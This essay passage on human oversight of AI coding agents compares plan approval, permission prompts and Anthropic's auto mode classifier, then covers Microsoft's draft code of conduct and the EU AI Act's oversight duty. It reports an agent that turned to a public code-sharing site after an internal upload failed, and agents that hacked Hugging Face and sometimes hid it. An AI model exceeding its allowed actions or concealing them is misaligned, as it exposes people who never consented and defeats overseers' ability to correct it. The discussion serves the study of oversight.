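This shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they catch 39% of dangerous plans, since many users probably reject a plan because they prefer another design. Users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes the work at a level they can judge. A permission prompt shows one of many commands, often in a form that takes effort to decode.

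Approving a plan is a kind of supervisory control, like choosing a temperature instead of operating the valve. But an agent may do things that weren't in the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. The user could not have rejected the public upload in advance, because the agent turned to it only after the internal upload failed.

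Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers rely on. When it launched auto mode, it wrote that users who already check every action carefully might lose some safety by switching. Although people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands, this advice makes sense if the reviewer knows the system, expects trouble and has only a few commands to check. Anthropic has not published a test of people in those conditions.

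Some experienced users already divide the work this way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and verifies each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Kai Zhou, who works on self-driving technology at Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's changes. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

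Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so their behavior is weak evidence of how ordinary users behave. Their choices are still sensible, because a mistake in a message to a colleague or in a change to a live system affects people who never agreed to rely on the agent, and the user often can't undo it.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has put more emphasis on keeping people in charge. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds. BNN Bloomberg reports in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) that the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the rules as a failure even if they complete the task. 杨 adds in *微软 AI 行为准则* (2026) that Microsoft is willing to give up some generality, autonomy or capability to keep its models controllable. The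 models may not widen their own tasks or adopt goals that people have not given them.

Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code of conduct for AI models, meant to guide their development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said the matter was urgent after a group of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft invited six weeks of public comment on the draft and planned to revise it by the end of the year. The company had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody can say how well models would follow it.

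The draft and auto mode conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft wants people to be able to correct and stop a model, which does not require them to approve every command. Its ban on widening a task covers the overeagerness that Anthropic's classifier tries to block. But Microsoft would train the restraint into the agent, while auto mode adds a separate check on what the agent does. A developer has good reason to use both, because training might fail in an unfamiliar situation and the classifier misses some dangerous actions.

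Neither approach ensures that a person will notice when to step in. A model that always accepts shutdown is safer than one that resists, but somebody has to give the order. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. If it had gone wrong at midnight, he probably wouldn't have stopped it until he woke up.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

European law also assigns this job to people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so the requirement would generally not apply to a coding agent used for ordinary programming.

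The duty was to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Companies can use the delay for more testing, but critics can fairly object that people affected by these systems must wait longer for the protection.

The word "effectively" makes the requirement difficult to meet. A company could claim to comply by having a person approve every action, but Anthropic's study suggests that such a person may stop very little. Replacing that person with a classifier might catch more dangerous actions and still not comply, because the Act requires oversight by human beings. The company would have a stronger case if people set the limits, reviewed plans and handled the few high-stakes actions, while a classifier checked the rest.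 It would still need evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes, which a record of how often they press "approve" would not provide.
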